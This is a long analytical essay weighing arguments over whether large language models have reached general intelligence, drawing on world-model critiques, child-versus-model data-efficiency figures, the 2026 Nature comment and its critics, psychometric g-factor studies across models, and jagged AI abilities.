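LeCun thinks LLMs are a dead end on the way to superintelligence because they learn about the world only through language, a view he repeated in a *Financial Times* interview covered by Storyboard18's *Godfather of AI Yann LeCun tells tech industry everything it knows about AI is wrong* (2026). In his view, they need a world model, an internal representation that lets a system predict what will happen if, say, someone pushes a glass off a table. His alternative, V-JEPA, learns from video and spatial data. Sutton similarly objects that predicting what people would say about the glass, which an LLM can do, is different from predicting what will happen to it.

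The two predictions usually agree, since people mostly say true things about falling glasses. Patel objects that critics define a world model by the process they think should produce it, when they ought to look at what the system can do. Marcus, a prominent critic, has moved some way towards this view. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (2026), he wrote that Astra explicitly builds and uses symbolic world models when it plays ARC Prize's unfamiliar games. In one game, it noted the current level, the orientation of a hub and the lengths of the moving parts, and worked out which control did what. Marcus had campaigned for such models for nearly a decade, and he said the key question was how robust this ability was. The games have fixed rules and nothing outside them matters, which is not true of a kitchen. So it is no longer plausible that LLMs build no world models at all, but the games are weak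 evidence of how well LLMs understand physical things.

Elon Musk and LeCun argued about this in public in November 2026. On 20 November the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced a proof, found with Claude, of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers. Two days later, without naming a model, Musk declared on X that superintelligence had undeniably arrived (El Cronista, 2026). In a post quoted by NDTV (2026), LeCun replied within hours that we still don't have level-5 autonomous cars, which can drive themselves in all conditions. Most 17-year-olds learn to drive in 20 hours of practice, he wrote, while Musk, who runs the carmaker Tesla, has billions of hours of training data. He added that no robot comes close to what an eight-year-old can do without training, and called this "a rather strange kind of superintelligence".

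He had already used the driving argument against Musk in April 2024, when he said AI lacked reasoning, planning, persistent memory and an understanding of the physical world, according to Hindustan Times' *Meta AI boss slams Elon Musk*. The claim about reasoning is much harder to defend now that a model has helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. The claim about the physical world has held up better.

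One user replied that a 17-year-old has had 17 years of training. At 16 waking hours a day, that is about 99,000 hours. A billion hours of driving data is 50 million times as much as 20 hours of practice, but only about 10,000 times as much as a whole childhood. That is still a very large gap, and the teenager spent hardly any of those 99,000 hours driving. They spent them on things like walking, catching balls, crossing roads and sitting in the back seat. LeCun can say that turning all this into driving, with only 20 more hours of practice, is exactly the ability he means.

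Another user told him that driverless cars already carry paying customers. They do, but only within areas their operators have chosen, which falls short of level 5. The comparison with an eight-year-old is harder to answer, and none of the replies NDTV quotes addresses it.

A better objection to LeCun is that these cars don't run on Claude or ChatGPT, so their limits don't directly show what a language model lacks. Moravec's paradox is the observation that theorems and chess are often easier for computers than seeing and moving, which every healthy child can do. A common explanation is that evolution spent hundreds of millions of years on movement and almost no time on mathematics. If so, how hard a task feels to us is a poor guide to how much intelligence it takes. That undermines Musk's inference from one great proof to superintelligence and weakens LeCun's inference from driving.

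### Learning from little data

Bach objects to how much LLMs have to read, and his own standard is very demanding. The system he describes to Musser would be more compact than a human being, and would learn and reason better after reading far less. Today's models fall far short of even human efficiency in learning from text. The usual comparison is that a child encounters about 100 million words by the age of 13, while an LLM trains on 15 trillion tokens, or 150,000 times as much.

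The figure for children comes from Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025), in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge*, who run a competition to train models on childlike amounts of text. They start from an estimate that children are exposed to 2 to 7 million words a year, including overheard speech. Over twelve years that makes 24 to 84 million, which they round up. Other estimates are broadly similar. *Large Language Models as Proxies for Theories of Human Linguistic Cognition* (2025) assumes 30,000 words a day, which comes to 142 million by age 13, and *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) gives a range of 50 to 200 million.

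The figure for the model also holds up. Meta trained Llama 3 on 15.6 trillion tokens, according to *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026). Newer models use more: the Chinese company's own report, *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), gives over 32 trillion. The main correction is that a token is shorter than a word. At about 1.3 tokens per word, the comparison looks like this:

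| | Child's words | Model's words | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, counting each token as a word | 100 million | 15 trillion | 150,000 |
| Llama 3, at 1.3 tokens per word | 100 million | 11.5 trillion | 115,000 |
| Llama 3 again, with a child who meets twice as many words | 200 million | 11.5 trillion | 58,000 |
| DeepSeek-V4, at 1.3 tokens per word | 100 million | 24.6 trillion | 246,000 |

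A factor of 150,000 is about right, and if anything low for a current model. Researchers often put the gap at three to four orders of magnitude, a factor of 1,000 to 10,000. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) gives this range in the same sentence as the figures 15 trillion and 100 million, which imply a gap of more than five orders of magnitude.

The ratio alone doesn't measure efficiency, because the child and the model end up knowing different things. Some of those trillions of tokens go toward knowledge no 13-year-old has, such as tax law, organic chemistry and a dozen programming languages. A fair test would compare the two on the same skill, and the competition run by Warstadt and colleagues comes close. Its best models trained on no more than 100 million words, though they could go over them many times, and still beat Llama 2, which had trained on trillions, on the competition's tests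 of grammar and language understanding. Evidently a network doesn't need trillions of words to learn much of English grammar. World knowledge seems harder to learn from so little text. *Baby Scale* (2026) trained models on transcripts of what individual young children heard. As the data grew, the models improved acceptably on grammar, but they improved less on word meaning and world knowledge than models trained on synthetic text.

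A sharper difference turns up in how learning speeds up. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, used parents' repeated reports on the vocabulary of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese. In his model, the odds that a child of age $t$ uses a particular word are

$$\frac{P}{1-P} = C\,t^{\kappa}$$

where $C$ depends on the child and on the difficulty of the word. If $\kappa$ is 1, every word a child hears counts equally, however old the child is. Frank's estimates of $\kappa$ ran from 10.6 to 13.3. Take a word that a one-year-old has a 0.1% chance of using. With $\kappa$ at 1, the chance at age two would be 0.2%. With $\kappa$ at 10.6, it would be about 61%.

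Frank then trained small language models on up to 24 million words of speech to children, and their $\kappa$ stayed around 1. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from one trip to the zoo. The models never sped up in this way. Some of the children's acceleration may come from getting better at talking, since the parents reported only words their children said. Frank also used GPT-2, an old design, and large LLMs can pick up a new word from a few examples in the context window. But he notes that LLMs typically acquire this ability only after far more data than any child gets.

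One reply to the data gap is that evolution plays the role of pretraining for a child. TBPN Digest's *andrej karpathy weighs in on whether llms are truly bitter lesson compliant* (2025) reports the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's example of a baby zebra, which runs within minutes of birth and can't have learned to do so by twitching at random. On this view, critics should compare a model's pretraining with evolution, and a child's learning with what the model does after pretraining.

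Evolution surely explains part of the gap in learning speed between people and LLMs, but it can't have supplied anything like a trained model's knowledge. The human genome has about 3 billion letters, or roughly 750 megabytes of data, and it has to encode the whole body as well as the brain. GPT-3's weights take up about 350 gigabytes at the usual 16-bit precision. Evolution also couldn't have prepared anyone for driving or algebra, which are too recent. It must mostly have given us a very good way of learning. If pretraining did the same for LLMs, they should be able to pick up new skills afterward as quickly as a child does, and keep them. In-context learning gives them some of that speed, but they lose what they learned when the context ends.

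The other reply is that children take in much more than words. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) warns that comparing people and models by token count may mislead, because people encounter language alongside much other information. As a rough estimate, if the eyes send the brain one megabyte a second, a child receives about 270 terabytes over 13 years of waking life, compared with around 60 terabytes in the model's 15 trillion tokens of text.

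But children born blind learn to talk and reason without most of those terabytes, so the volume of data can't explain the difference. Much of the data is also repetitive. And if sensory data were the answer, driving should be the task machines learn fastest, because they have far more footage of it than any learner driver. The reply does show that 150,000 is not a ratio of total experience, but it doesn't show that the models learn as efficiently as children.

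### Originality

Goertzel's verdict that Astra lacks a creative spark is one expert's impression. He also said that it only does what he could do himself, but that is a high standard, since he has spent decades in AI research and most people couldn't do what he does either. He was speaking in September 2026, two months before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which had been an open problem for more than 160 years.

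A critic can reply that Bernhard Riemann posed that problem in 1859, and that finding new questions and concepts is the deeper kind of originality. Javed similarly argues that current systems can't form new abstractions from their own experience and then plan with them, which he thinks great scientific shifts depend on. Patel, summarising Sutton's case, says a model trained only on text from 1900 would not come up with relativity.

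Almost no human would have come up with relativity either, so if AGI means matching the general intelligence of ordinary people, it can't require Einstein's. Javed's more modest example avoids this problem. Elite athletes often invent private names for movements because they have noticed something in their own practice that no coach described to them. Most people do a little of this at work or at home, so a system that never did it would lack something ordinary. Goertzel's experience doesn't settle whether Astra can do this, since a user who gives a model his own problems, framed in his own terms, leaves it little room to find others.

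### Part of intelligence, or the human route to it

Even if the critics are right about what the models lack, general intelligence may not require it. An ability could be part of what we mean by intelligence, how humans happen to become intelligent, or a separate faculty that usually comes with intelligence. Evidence from brain damage is one way to tell which. Musser notes that people who lose the ability to speak or understand words can still do maths, play chess and compose music, so in humans language is separate from much of thinking.

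The same reasoning applies to lasting memory. People with severe amnesia can't retain new events, yet many of them still reason, joke and follow an argument for as long as they can hold it in mind. We don't call them unintelligent, but we wouldn't give them a job that depends on remembering new events. A frozen LLM could also be intelligent and still lack the ability to adapt over weeks and months that most people expect of AGI.

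McCarthy's definition makes the ability to achieve goals part of intelligence, but it doesn't specify whose goals they must be. An accountant who spends all day on other people's tax returns is using her own intelligence, so getting its task from a user shouldn't disqualify an agent from counting as intelligent.

People born blind or unable to move their limbs grow up as intelligent as anyone else, so sight and skilled movement seem to be separate from intelligence. Sutton would disagree. He told Patel that if we understood a squirrel, we would be almost all the way to understanding human intelligence. He may well be right about how human intelligence evolved, but LLMs can do advanced mathematics without being able to do what a squirrel does, so abilities can be acquired in a different order. LeCun can fall back on a better position, that intelligence depends on grasping physical cause and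 effect rather than on having limbs. Someone who has never been able to lift a plate can still see that a stack of them is about to fall, and a system that couldn't work this out from a description or a picture would lack part of ordinary intelligence.

It is hardest to say whether general intelligence requires learning from little data. Chollet defines intelligence by this ability. One could instead argue that humans have to learn quickly because we don't live long, and that a machine that can get through hundreds of thousands of years of reading in a couple of months doesn't need to. That argument works for chemistry or French, where there is plenty to read, but not for a new client, a new machine on the factory floor or a family's habits, because nobody will ever write trillions of words about them.

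## The view that language models already are generally intelligent

Most people who think AGI has already arrived admit that the models have serious gaps. In their 2023 essay *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here*, Agüera y Arcas and Norvig acknowledged that the models of the time invented court cases, repeated biases from their training data and got simple arithmetic wrong. They compared these models to ENIAC, a 1945 computer that was slow, unreliable and short of memory. ENIAC still counts as the first general-purpose electronic computer because its users could program it with loops and conditional steps, which they couldn't do with earlier machines.

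On this view, how general a system is doesn't depend on how good it is. MYCIN, a medical program from the 1970s, could only diagnose bacterial infections and recommend treatments, because its makers had decided in advance what it was for. An LLM can attempt tasks its makers never thought of, because a user can describe them. The essay's example is "equiantonyms", an invented word for opposites with the same number of letters. A user can explain the idea in one sentence, and a model that has learned it might answer "give" and "take". Agüera y Arcas and Norvig also point to the range of topics, languages and media that the models handle, but they think this ability to learn a task from a description matters most.

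They don't say how weak a general system can be. A program that answers every request with random words also accepts any task, but nobody would call it general, so there has to be some minimum. Theirs is that the models perform competently at almost any task that people can do, describe in words and score. That is hard to reconcile with the arithmetic mistakes, and it brings back the question of performance level, which they wanted to keep separate.

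With enough time and storage, a general-purpose computer can carry out any computation that a faster one can, so ENIAC's slowness didn't limit the kinds of problem it could solve. Nobody has shown that a weak language model can solve whatever a strong one can if it runs for longer. Kenny Easwaran, a philosopher commenting on the post *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?* on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, doubts that Turing, who worked out this idea of universality for computation, would have applied it to intelligence at all.

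Marcus (2023) replied to the essay a week later in *Reports of the birth of AGI are greatly exaggerated*. He recalled that Marvin Minsky, one of the founders of AI research, apparently thought in the 1960s that computer vision would take a summer to solve. Minsky's mistake is a fair warning about AI researchers' predictions, but Agüera y Arcas and Norvig were describing existing models.

### Does language bring the rest with it?

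Agüera y Arcas suggests to Musser that training on text should produce general abilities because language is an "AGI-complete" task, meaning that a system that masters it gains a much broader capacity. Predicting text takes knowledge of the subject as well as grammar. A model that has to continue "the custard curdled because" will do better if it has learned something about eggs and heat, and people have written about nearly everything they do. People also use language to set each other tasks, so a model that follows instructions can attempt an open-ended range of them, and it can call on other programs for the tasks it does badly.

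His 2025 book goes further. According to a summary by Poggio Lab at MIT, it argues that intelligence is prediction, whatever the predictor is made of. LLMs are intelligent by that definition, but a critic who doesn't already agree has little reason to accept it.

The idea that language requires general intelligence is older than LLMs. A commenter on Astral Codex Ten recalls that people in the field widely assumed a machine would need AGI to handle ordinary language fluently. Now that machines do, either they have general intelligence or the assumption was wrong. When a similar question arose about chess, most people concluded that the assumption was wrong.

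The main objection comes from studies of the brain. *Dissociating language and thought in large language models* (Mahowald, Blank and Tenenbaum, 2023) distinguishes formal linguistic competence (knowing the rules and patterns of a language) from functional competence (using language to do things in the world). In people, the two rely on different neural mechanisms, so someone who loses language after brain damage can still reason, and even work out what other people are thinking (*Large Language Models*, 2023).

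This shows that thought can survive the loss of language. Critics of LLMs need to show the reverse, that language can be fluent without much thought behind it. Mahowald and colleagues believed that the models of 2023 came fairly close to this, with surprisingly good formal competence and patchy functional competence. Their assessment is too old to be much evidence about current models, but the distinction between formal and functional competence is still useful because it explains why fluency is poor evidence of reasoning.

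Agüera y Arcas answers that LLMs, unlike people, have no clean separation between language and reasoning. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) tested this on five small open models. For each of ten tasks, the researchers looked for the smallest part of the network that could keep most of the model's performance by itself. Five tasks were about form, such as choosing "are" after "the keys on the cabinet", and five were about function, such as naming a country's capital. The parts for any two tasks typically shared only about 11% of their combined connections. Even two formal tasks shared only 15%, so the models had no single language network like the brain's. But the part for one formal task was somewhat better at other formal tasks than at functional ones. Agüera y Arcas is therefore roughly right that these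 models lack a separate language faculty, although different tasks still rely on mostly different connections.

### The case made in *Nature*

In February 2026, *Nature* published a comment by Eddy Keming Chen, Mikhail Belkin, Leon Bergen and David Danks, "Does AI already have human-level intelligence? The evidence is clear". The four work in philosophy, machine learning, linguistics and data science. They start from an informal definition: a system has general intelligence if it can do almost all the cognitive tasks a human can do. They accept that any exact threshold is arbitrary but think we can recognise clear cases without one.

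According to Johnson, who wrote about the comment for the University of California, Chen and colleagues say general intelligence requires both breadth (ability in many areas) and depth (strong performance in them). They reject some requirements that people tend to add. A generally intelligent system needn't be perfect or master every subject, since no human meets those standards. It also needn't work like a human brain or be superintelligent.

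Chen and colleagues sort the evidence into three levels. The lowest is basic literacy and adequate conversation, as in the Turing test. In 2025, other researchers at their university found that judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they chose the actual humans. The middle level is expert performance, such as winning a gold medal at an olympiad, solving doctoral-level problems in several fields, and reasoning competently about practical and creative tasks. The top level is revolutionary scientific discovery. Chen and colleagues argue that LLMs have reached the first two levels, and that we credit other people with general intelligence on much weaker evidence. They don't think general intelligence requires the third level, which few humans reach.

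Much of the comment answers objections. Several philosophers attacked these answers in the discussion under Daily Nous's post:

| Objection to LLMs | Chen and colleagues' answer | Reply |
|---|---|---|
| They have no body | We would call an alien intelligent if it only spoke to us by radio, and Stephen Hawking's disability didn't make him less intelligent | Conner: Hawking had a body, and the real issue is learning from feedback |
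| They have no goals of their own | The Oracle of Delphi would be intelligent even if it only answered questions | Conner: general intelligence may require forming new goals in new situations |
| They need too much data | A chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a year | Freschi: the huge gap suggests that babies recognise patterns while LLMs rely on volume |
| They make things up | People have false memories and state them confidently | Freschi: the models' errors are of a different kind from ours |
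| They have no model of the world | Having one only means being able to say what would happen if things were different | Hasan: this conflicts with Searle's argument about understanding and doesn't address it |

The chess answer is good if we only care how well someone plays. It won't persuade Chollet, who measures intelligence by how much experience a skill takes to learn, and so considers the player who needed one year more intelligent. Daniel Story, another philosopher in the discussion, objects that Chen and colleagues define general intelligence by what humans can do, but call it anthropocentric when critics demand movement. They could reasonably reply that moving isn't a cognitive task, but they would then need to say which human abilities count as cognitive and why.

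*Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus's longer version of their reply in *Nature*, adds evidence on errors from a 2025 study in which people and LLMs judged the reliability of news sources. Their final ratings often matched. But when the evidence was thin or mixed, the people often lowered their confidence or declined to judge, while the models tended to give confident answers. This is more damaging than the fact that models make mistakes, because we can work with a colleague who is sometimes wrong if she usually has some idea when she might be.

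They also argue that very different processes can produce the same behaviour. In a 1964 experiment, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they had never seen before, but nobody concluded that pigeons were good at abstract reasoning. This is a convincing argument against relying on a single test, but it works less well against Chen and colleagues, whose case rests on success in many unrelated fields.

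Quattrociocchi and colleagues also discount the open mathematical problems that AI had solved by early 2026. They attribute the proofs to a rapid search through known techniques, and point out that some of the problems had stayed open mainly because they were obscure. That may be true, but many human proofs also combine known techniques.

*Turing cycles* (2026), a blog post, objects more to the question than to the evidence. It criticizes the *Nature* comment for shifting from "general intelligence" to "AGI", a term that brings to mind science-fiction robots. The post treats human-level intelligence as a mix of related abilities, so it answers the title question by saying that the models have it in one sense and lack it in another.

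### Judging machines by the evidence we accept from people

Chen and colleagues' central principle is that we should judge machines as we judge each other. We decide whether someone understands by what they say and do and by the problems they can solve, without looking inside their head. Chen and colleagues think that demanding more from a machine is a bias in our own favour.

The trouble is that evidence can be good for people and bad for something else. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, compare giving an LLM a human intelligence test to putting a heart monitor on a robot arm. The monitor may show a number, but a reading of zero wouldn't mean that the robot had died. They express the problem with a standard formula from psychology, in which the score on test question $i$ is

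$$X_i = \alpha_i + \lambda_i\,\xi + \varepsilon_i$$

Here $\xi$ is the ability the test is meant to measure, $\lambda_i$ is how strongly the answer depends on that ability, $\alpha_i$ is the score somebody would get at an ability of zero, and $\varepsilon_i$ is random error. The test works equally well for two groups only if the same ability leads to the same pattern of scores in both. Psychologists call this measurement invariance.

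Suppose that an exam question in contract law is meant to measure reasoning, on a scale from 0 to 1. For people, let $\alpha$ be 0.2 and $\lambda$ be 0.6. Ignoring random error, someone with a reasoning ability of 1 scores 0.8, and someone with an ability of 0 scores 0.2. Now take a system that has memorised thousands of past papers, so that its $\alpha$ is 0.8 and its $\lambda$ is 0. It will score 0.8 even if it can't reason at all. An examiner who didn't know this would put it on a level with the best human candidate. (These numbers are invented, and a real model's $\lambda$ needn't be 0.)

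Besides recall, shortcuts and uneven abilities can also spoil the comparison between models' and people's test scores. *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025), a review, describes results in which reasoning models such as OpenAI's o3 matched human accuracy but often used shortcuts that the test's designers hadn't intended. Chilson and Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence*, expect AI to combine superhuman ability in some areas with subhuman ability in others. If so, a model that does well on a hard test may still fail at easier things that a person with the same score could do.

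Tim Maudlin, a philosopher of physics, argues in the Daily Nous discussion that we aren't biased if we take into account that engineers built LLMs to produce humanlike text. He gives the analogy of an apple in a grocery shop. A quick glance is enough to tell that it grew on a tree, but we would look more carefully if we knew that a lot of people had been working hard to make convincing fake apples.

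That much seems right, but Maudlin also holds that output alone could never show that a system is intelligent, because a large enough look-up table, much like Block's machine, could produce the same output. He expects the objection that such a table wouldn't fit in the universe, and cites LLMs as proof that a far smaller unintelligent system can give mostly good answers. But this reply assumes that LLMs are unintelligent, which is what he and Chen are arguing about.

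The principle needs amending, but we need not abandon it. If we learn that a student saw an exam paper in advance, we discount her result and give her new questions. We can do the same with a model, without requiring it to have a human brain or a childhood. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig accept most of this. They warned in 2023 that developers often tune models narrowly to the kinds of question in an exam, so that a pass means less than it would for a person, and they favoured new questions that nobody could answer from memory. But they reject any requirement that an intelligent system be built in a particular way. If the new questions are varied enough, the two sides ask for nearly the same thing, because a system that keeps answering them correctly is very unlikely to be relying on recall.

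By this standard, the evidence in the *Nature* comment varies in strength. Conversation is weak evidence, since the models were trained on an enormous amount of it. Olympiad medals are stronger evidence because the problems are new each year, although new problems can resemble old ones.

### What the training objective leaves open

Another letter in *Nature* rejects the comparison with people altogether. Vannacci (2026), in *AI and the human mind*, points out that nobody fully understands how human minds produce behaviour, so we have no alternative to explaining it by intelligence. He says we do have an alternative for LLMs, because we know that they work by "statistical optimization of token prediction" and this is enough to explain what they do.

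But that phrase describes what developers trained the models to do, and gives very little information about how the trained network does it. Scott Alexander compares the training to evolution, which selected human beings for reproduction and produced people who do sums. In his Astral Codex Ten post he admits that the comparison is slightly off, because evolution is more like the AI company, which decides how the system will learn. Next-token prediction is more like the brain's own learning, which many neuroscientists think works by predicting the next sensory input. Knowing that tigers pounce helps a person predict what a tiger is about to do. A child may learn to add partly because adding is the only reliable way to predict what the teacher will say after "three plus three is". Neither the child nor the person facing the tiger feels that they are predicting sense data.

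Grzankowski, Downes and Forber (2024) give two further arguments in *LLMs are Not Just Next Token Predictors*. One is that a thing's function can change. Play-Doh started out as a wallpaper cleaner, but it became a toy once children played with it and the manufacturer began to change the product to suit them. WD-40 is still a product for displacing water, even though people use it as a lubricant, because the company has hardly altered the formula for that purpose. LLMs are like Play-Doh because developers train them further to answer questions and give advice.

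This is a good reason to drop the word "just", but it concerns what LLMs are for. A system trained to give advice could still do so by recalling other people's advice.

Their second argument is that next-token prediction isn't enough to explain what a model can do. A model trained to answer questions about baseball and one trained to give baking advice would both predict the next token, so that fact can't explain why the first could answer questions about pitchers but not about whisking eggs. To explain the difference, we need to know what each network has learned about how words and sentences fit together. Vannacci's letter faces the same problem. If token prediction were enough to explain what a model does, it would have to explain why one model can solve a problem that another can't, when developers trained both to predict tokens.

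Still, none of this shows that any LLM reasons. Many different mechanisms can satisfy the same objective, and some of them are unintelligent. Evolution selected for reproduction and produced mathematicians, but it also produced barnacles and oak trees, which reproduce successfully without mathematics.

Training on prediction sometimes fails to produce the mechanism we would want. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) designed a simple planning task that two kinds of network failed to learn when trained this way. They failed because, during training, the network is always given the correct earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. Suppose it has to learn routes on a map where several roads lead out from a central square, each to a different village. Choosing the right road takes some planning, but in training the network is given the correct first step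 before it has to predict the second, and from then on it only has to follow the road. It can get nearly every token right without learning to plan, and when it has to find a route by itself, it picks a road at random. Bachmann and Nagarajan had some early success with a small change to the training that made the networks predict several tokens ahead.

The argument from the training objective refutes only the claim that a system trained to predict text cannot reason or understand. The *Atlantic* writer Tyler Austin Harper, for example, makes this claim when he says that LLMs "do not, cannot, and will not" understand anything, as quoted in The Argument's *When "technically true" becomes "actually misleading"*, the column that prompted Alexander's post. Refuting "cannot" doesn't show that LLMs do understand. One commenter on Alexander's post said roughly that a model might be intelligent or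 might never be, but knowing that it is a next-token predictor doesn't help us decide.

### Who is moving the bar?

Supporters of the view that AGI is here often complain that critics raise the standard whenever a machine meets it. The usual example is chess. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes how chess long stood in for thinking. After IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997, chess suddenly mattered much less in discussions of intelligence. The article cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people redraw the borders of "real intelligence" after each such success, to keep themselves inside and machines out.

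Deep Blue showed, though, that a machine could win at chess without being able to do anything else, which was a decent reason to stop using chess as a test of general ability. Block published his objection to the Turing test in 1981, more than forty years before GPT-4.5 passed it, so not every critic waited for a machine to pass a test before rejecting it. The complaint is fair against people who accept a test and find fault with it only after a machine has passed.

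Critics reply that promoters lower the standard for AGI until existing products meet it. *Rumors of Artificial General Intelligence Have Been Greatly Exaggerated* (2023), a podcast episode by Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna, called Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's essay "a maze of hype and moving goalposts". The essay does set a much lower standard than OpenAI's 2018 charter. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig applied the term AGI to models that they said weren't fully qualified to practise law or medicine.

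But they had never adopted OpenAI's definition, and Legg and Hutter's earlier definition of intelligence had no threshold. It would be more serious for a company to lower a standard it had set for itself. OpenAI wrote the charter, so when it suggests AGI may have arrived with Astra, it owes the public evidence that Astra can outperform people at most paid work without close supervision.

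## The view that AGI is not a single threshold

Some researchers think "Is this AGI?" has no yes-or-no answer, either because intelligence is a bundle of abilities and a system can have some without the others, or because a system can only be general over a particular range of tasks. They therefore doubt that there is a single bar for AGI, which people assume when they argue about who is moving it.

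### The general factor in people

Psychologists have asked for more than a century whether human abilities vary independently of one another. In 1904 Charles Spearman found that children who scored high on one mental test usually scored above average on the others. He proposed that a single factor, general intelligence or *g*, explained this pattern.

To see how strong the pattern is, researchers look for the one weighted total of test scores that captures as much as possible of the differences between people. If $K$ tests all correlate with one another at $r$, the share it captures is

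$$\text{share} = \frac{1 + (K-1)\,r}{K}$$

The first principal component would explain 20% of the variance in scores on five unrelated tests, and 60% if every pair of tests correlated at 0.5. In human test batteries, it typically explains 40 to 60%. This component, called *g*, is also stable across batteries, with correlations above 0.95, and it predicts how people do at school and at work.

Nobody has settled what causes *g*, the factor that summarizes the correlations between people's scores on different mental tests. Spearman thought of it as a kind of mental energy. But in 1916 Godfrey Thomson argued that the same correlations would appear if each test drew on a sample of many small abilities, because any two tests would then share some of them. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, therefore distinguishes *g* as a summary of correlations, which is well established, from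 *g* as a single mental capacity, which is not.

### One factor across models

Krakauer then treated each language model as a test-taker. He collected scores for 39 models, released between February 2019 and December 2025, on 14 benchmarks (standard sets of test questions), though more than half of the possible scores were missing. For his main analysis he used the 19 models with scores on all five core benchmarks, which covered general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics, programming and graduate-level science.

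Two other studies used more models. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) analysed 156. *One Capability or Many* (Zhu, 2026) used a July 2026 leaderboard that included four benchmarks imitating paid work, and counted each reasoning setting of a model as a separate entry.

| | Models | Tests | Share captured by one factor |
|---|---|---|---|
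| People, typical batteries | – | varies | 40–60% |
| Krakauer, all complete cases | 19 | 5 | 90% |
| The same, with the trend over time removed | 19 | 5 | 77% |
| Krakauer, March 2023 to March 2024 | 7 | 5 | 92% |
| Krakauer, April to September 2024 | 7 | 5 | 77% |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% |
| Zhu | 96 | 12 | 79% |

One factor still explains most of the differences between models, more than *g* does in people. The "fall" in Krakauer's title is the drop in that share from 92% to 77% during 2024. He thinks it fell because companies had all been building bigger versions of the same thing, then began to specialise in long reasoning, code or tool use. After September 2024 the share fell to 64%, but that figure is based on four models and four tests.

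The evidence for a fall is weak. Krakauer's significance tests confirm only one factor in each period, but they don't show whether a 15-point drop between two groups of seven models could be due to chance. Correlations also shrink when most models score near the top of a test, because the remaining differences are largely noise.

He also subtracted the general factor and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. He reads this as a trade-off, in which a model gets better at code by getting worse at knowledge, but the subtraction alone would produce most of this effect. If you subtract each student's average from their marks on five equally weighted tests, the remainders must sum to zero, so the correlations between them average about −0.25.

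There is better evidence that a single score misses some differences between models' abilities. Zhu found that several factors predicted a model's score on an unseen benchmark slightly better than one factor did, at least with the most accurate statistical methods. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) rates models on a single scale, which works well, but it cites an analysis that found a second dimension called "Claudiness". This dimension describes strong coding with weak vision and mathematics, a profile common in Claude models at the time.

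### What a factor across models can't show

A *g* factor shows only that strengths tend to go together. It is no sign of human-level ability, since researchers have found one in mice. The correlations between models' scores in mathematics and coding would be the same even if every model were very bad at remembering clients' names.

Models are also an unusual population because their scores vary with release date and size, much as children's scores vary with age. If children aged 5 to 15 were tested on reading, arithmetic and throwing a ball, one factor would explain most of the results, and it would mostly be age. Release date accounts for about half the variation in Zhu's main factor. In *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, Kearns (2026) found a factor that explained 72% of the variation the tests shared, and the number of weights accounted for nearly half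 the differences between models on that factor.

Kearns then adjusted the analysis for model size and for the S-shaped curve that scores tend to follow as size increases. The dominant factor split into two, with 41% and 36%. Almost the same split appeared when Kearns used the S-shaped curve but left size out, so the number of "intelligences" in a table of scores depends partly on which curve the analyst fits.

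Companies may also withhold models that do badly, and they train the rest on overlapping text and tune them to well-known benchmarks. *AI Cartography* (Hardy, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) adds that many of the roughly 4,000 entries on one popular leaderboard are adapted or merged copies of a few original models. Counting them all is a bit like measuring human intelligence by repeatedly testing a few families. The paper's best-fitting statistical model had one general factor plus a separate factor for each benchmark.

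Even where people and models both show a general factor, different things can be hard for them. In one of the tests Haznitrama and colleagues used, a player searches boxes for hidden tokens and should avoid boxes already ruled out. People had most difficulty remembering which boxes they had opened. The models were given the full history, but several still failed to keep track of the boxes when they were shown in a picture. Adding a text description raised GPT-5's score from 0.63 to 0.99 out of 1. For eight of the ten models, difficulty for people and difficulty for the model were not positively related. The study had only 11 human participants for this test and its models date from 2025, but it shows why a high general factor doesn't make a model's mistakes predictable.

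### Jagged ability

The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell discusses this unevenness, often called jagged intelligence, in an essay for The Yale Review. She writes that one skill often predicts similar skills in people but not in AI. One of her examples is a word problem about a boy who picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but 5 of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, because the kiwis' size doesn't affect the count. Researchers at Apple found that the models they tested did much worse when problems included such irrelevant details.

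This is compatible with the strong correlations across models, because those correlations compare average scores, which can hide failures on easy problems. Suppose model A gets 90% in both mathematics and coding, and model B gets 60% in both. Skill in one subject predicts skill in the other perfectly, yet the 10% that A gets wrong may include problems any child could do. *BenchScope* (2026) looked at individual programming tasks in one benchmark and found that the main factor captured only 16.5% of the differences between models. That figure is low partly because luck matters more on one task than in a total, but it fits what Mitchell describes.

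The main problem for users is that they can't predict where a model will fail. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) cites a 2023 experiment in which AI improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and made it worse on others that looked similar. *LLM Jaggedness Unlocks Scientific Creativity* (2026) lists other kinds of unevenness, including cases where a larger model or more reasoning gave worse results.

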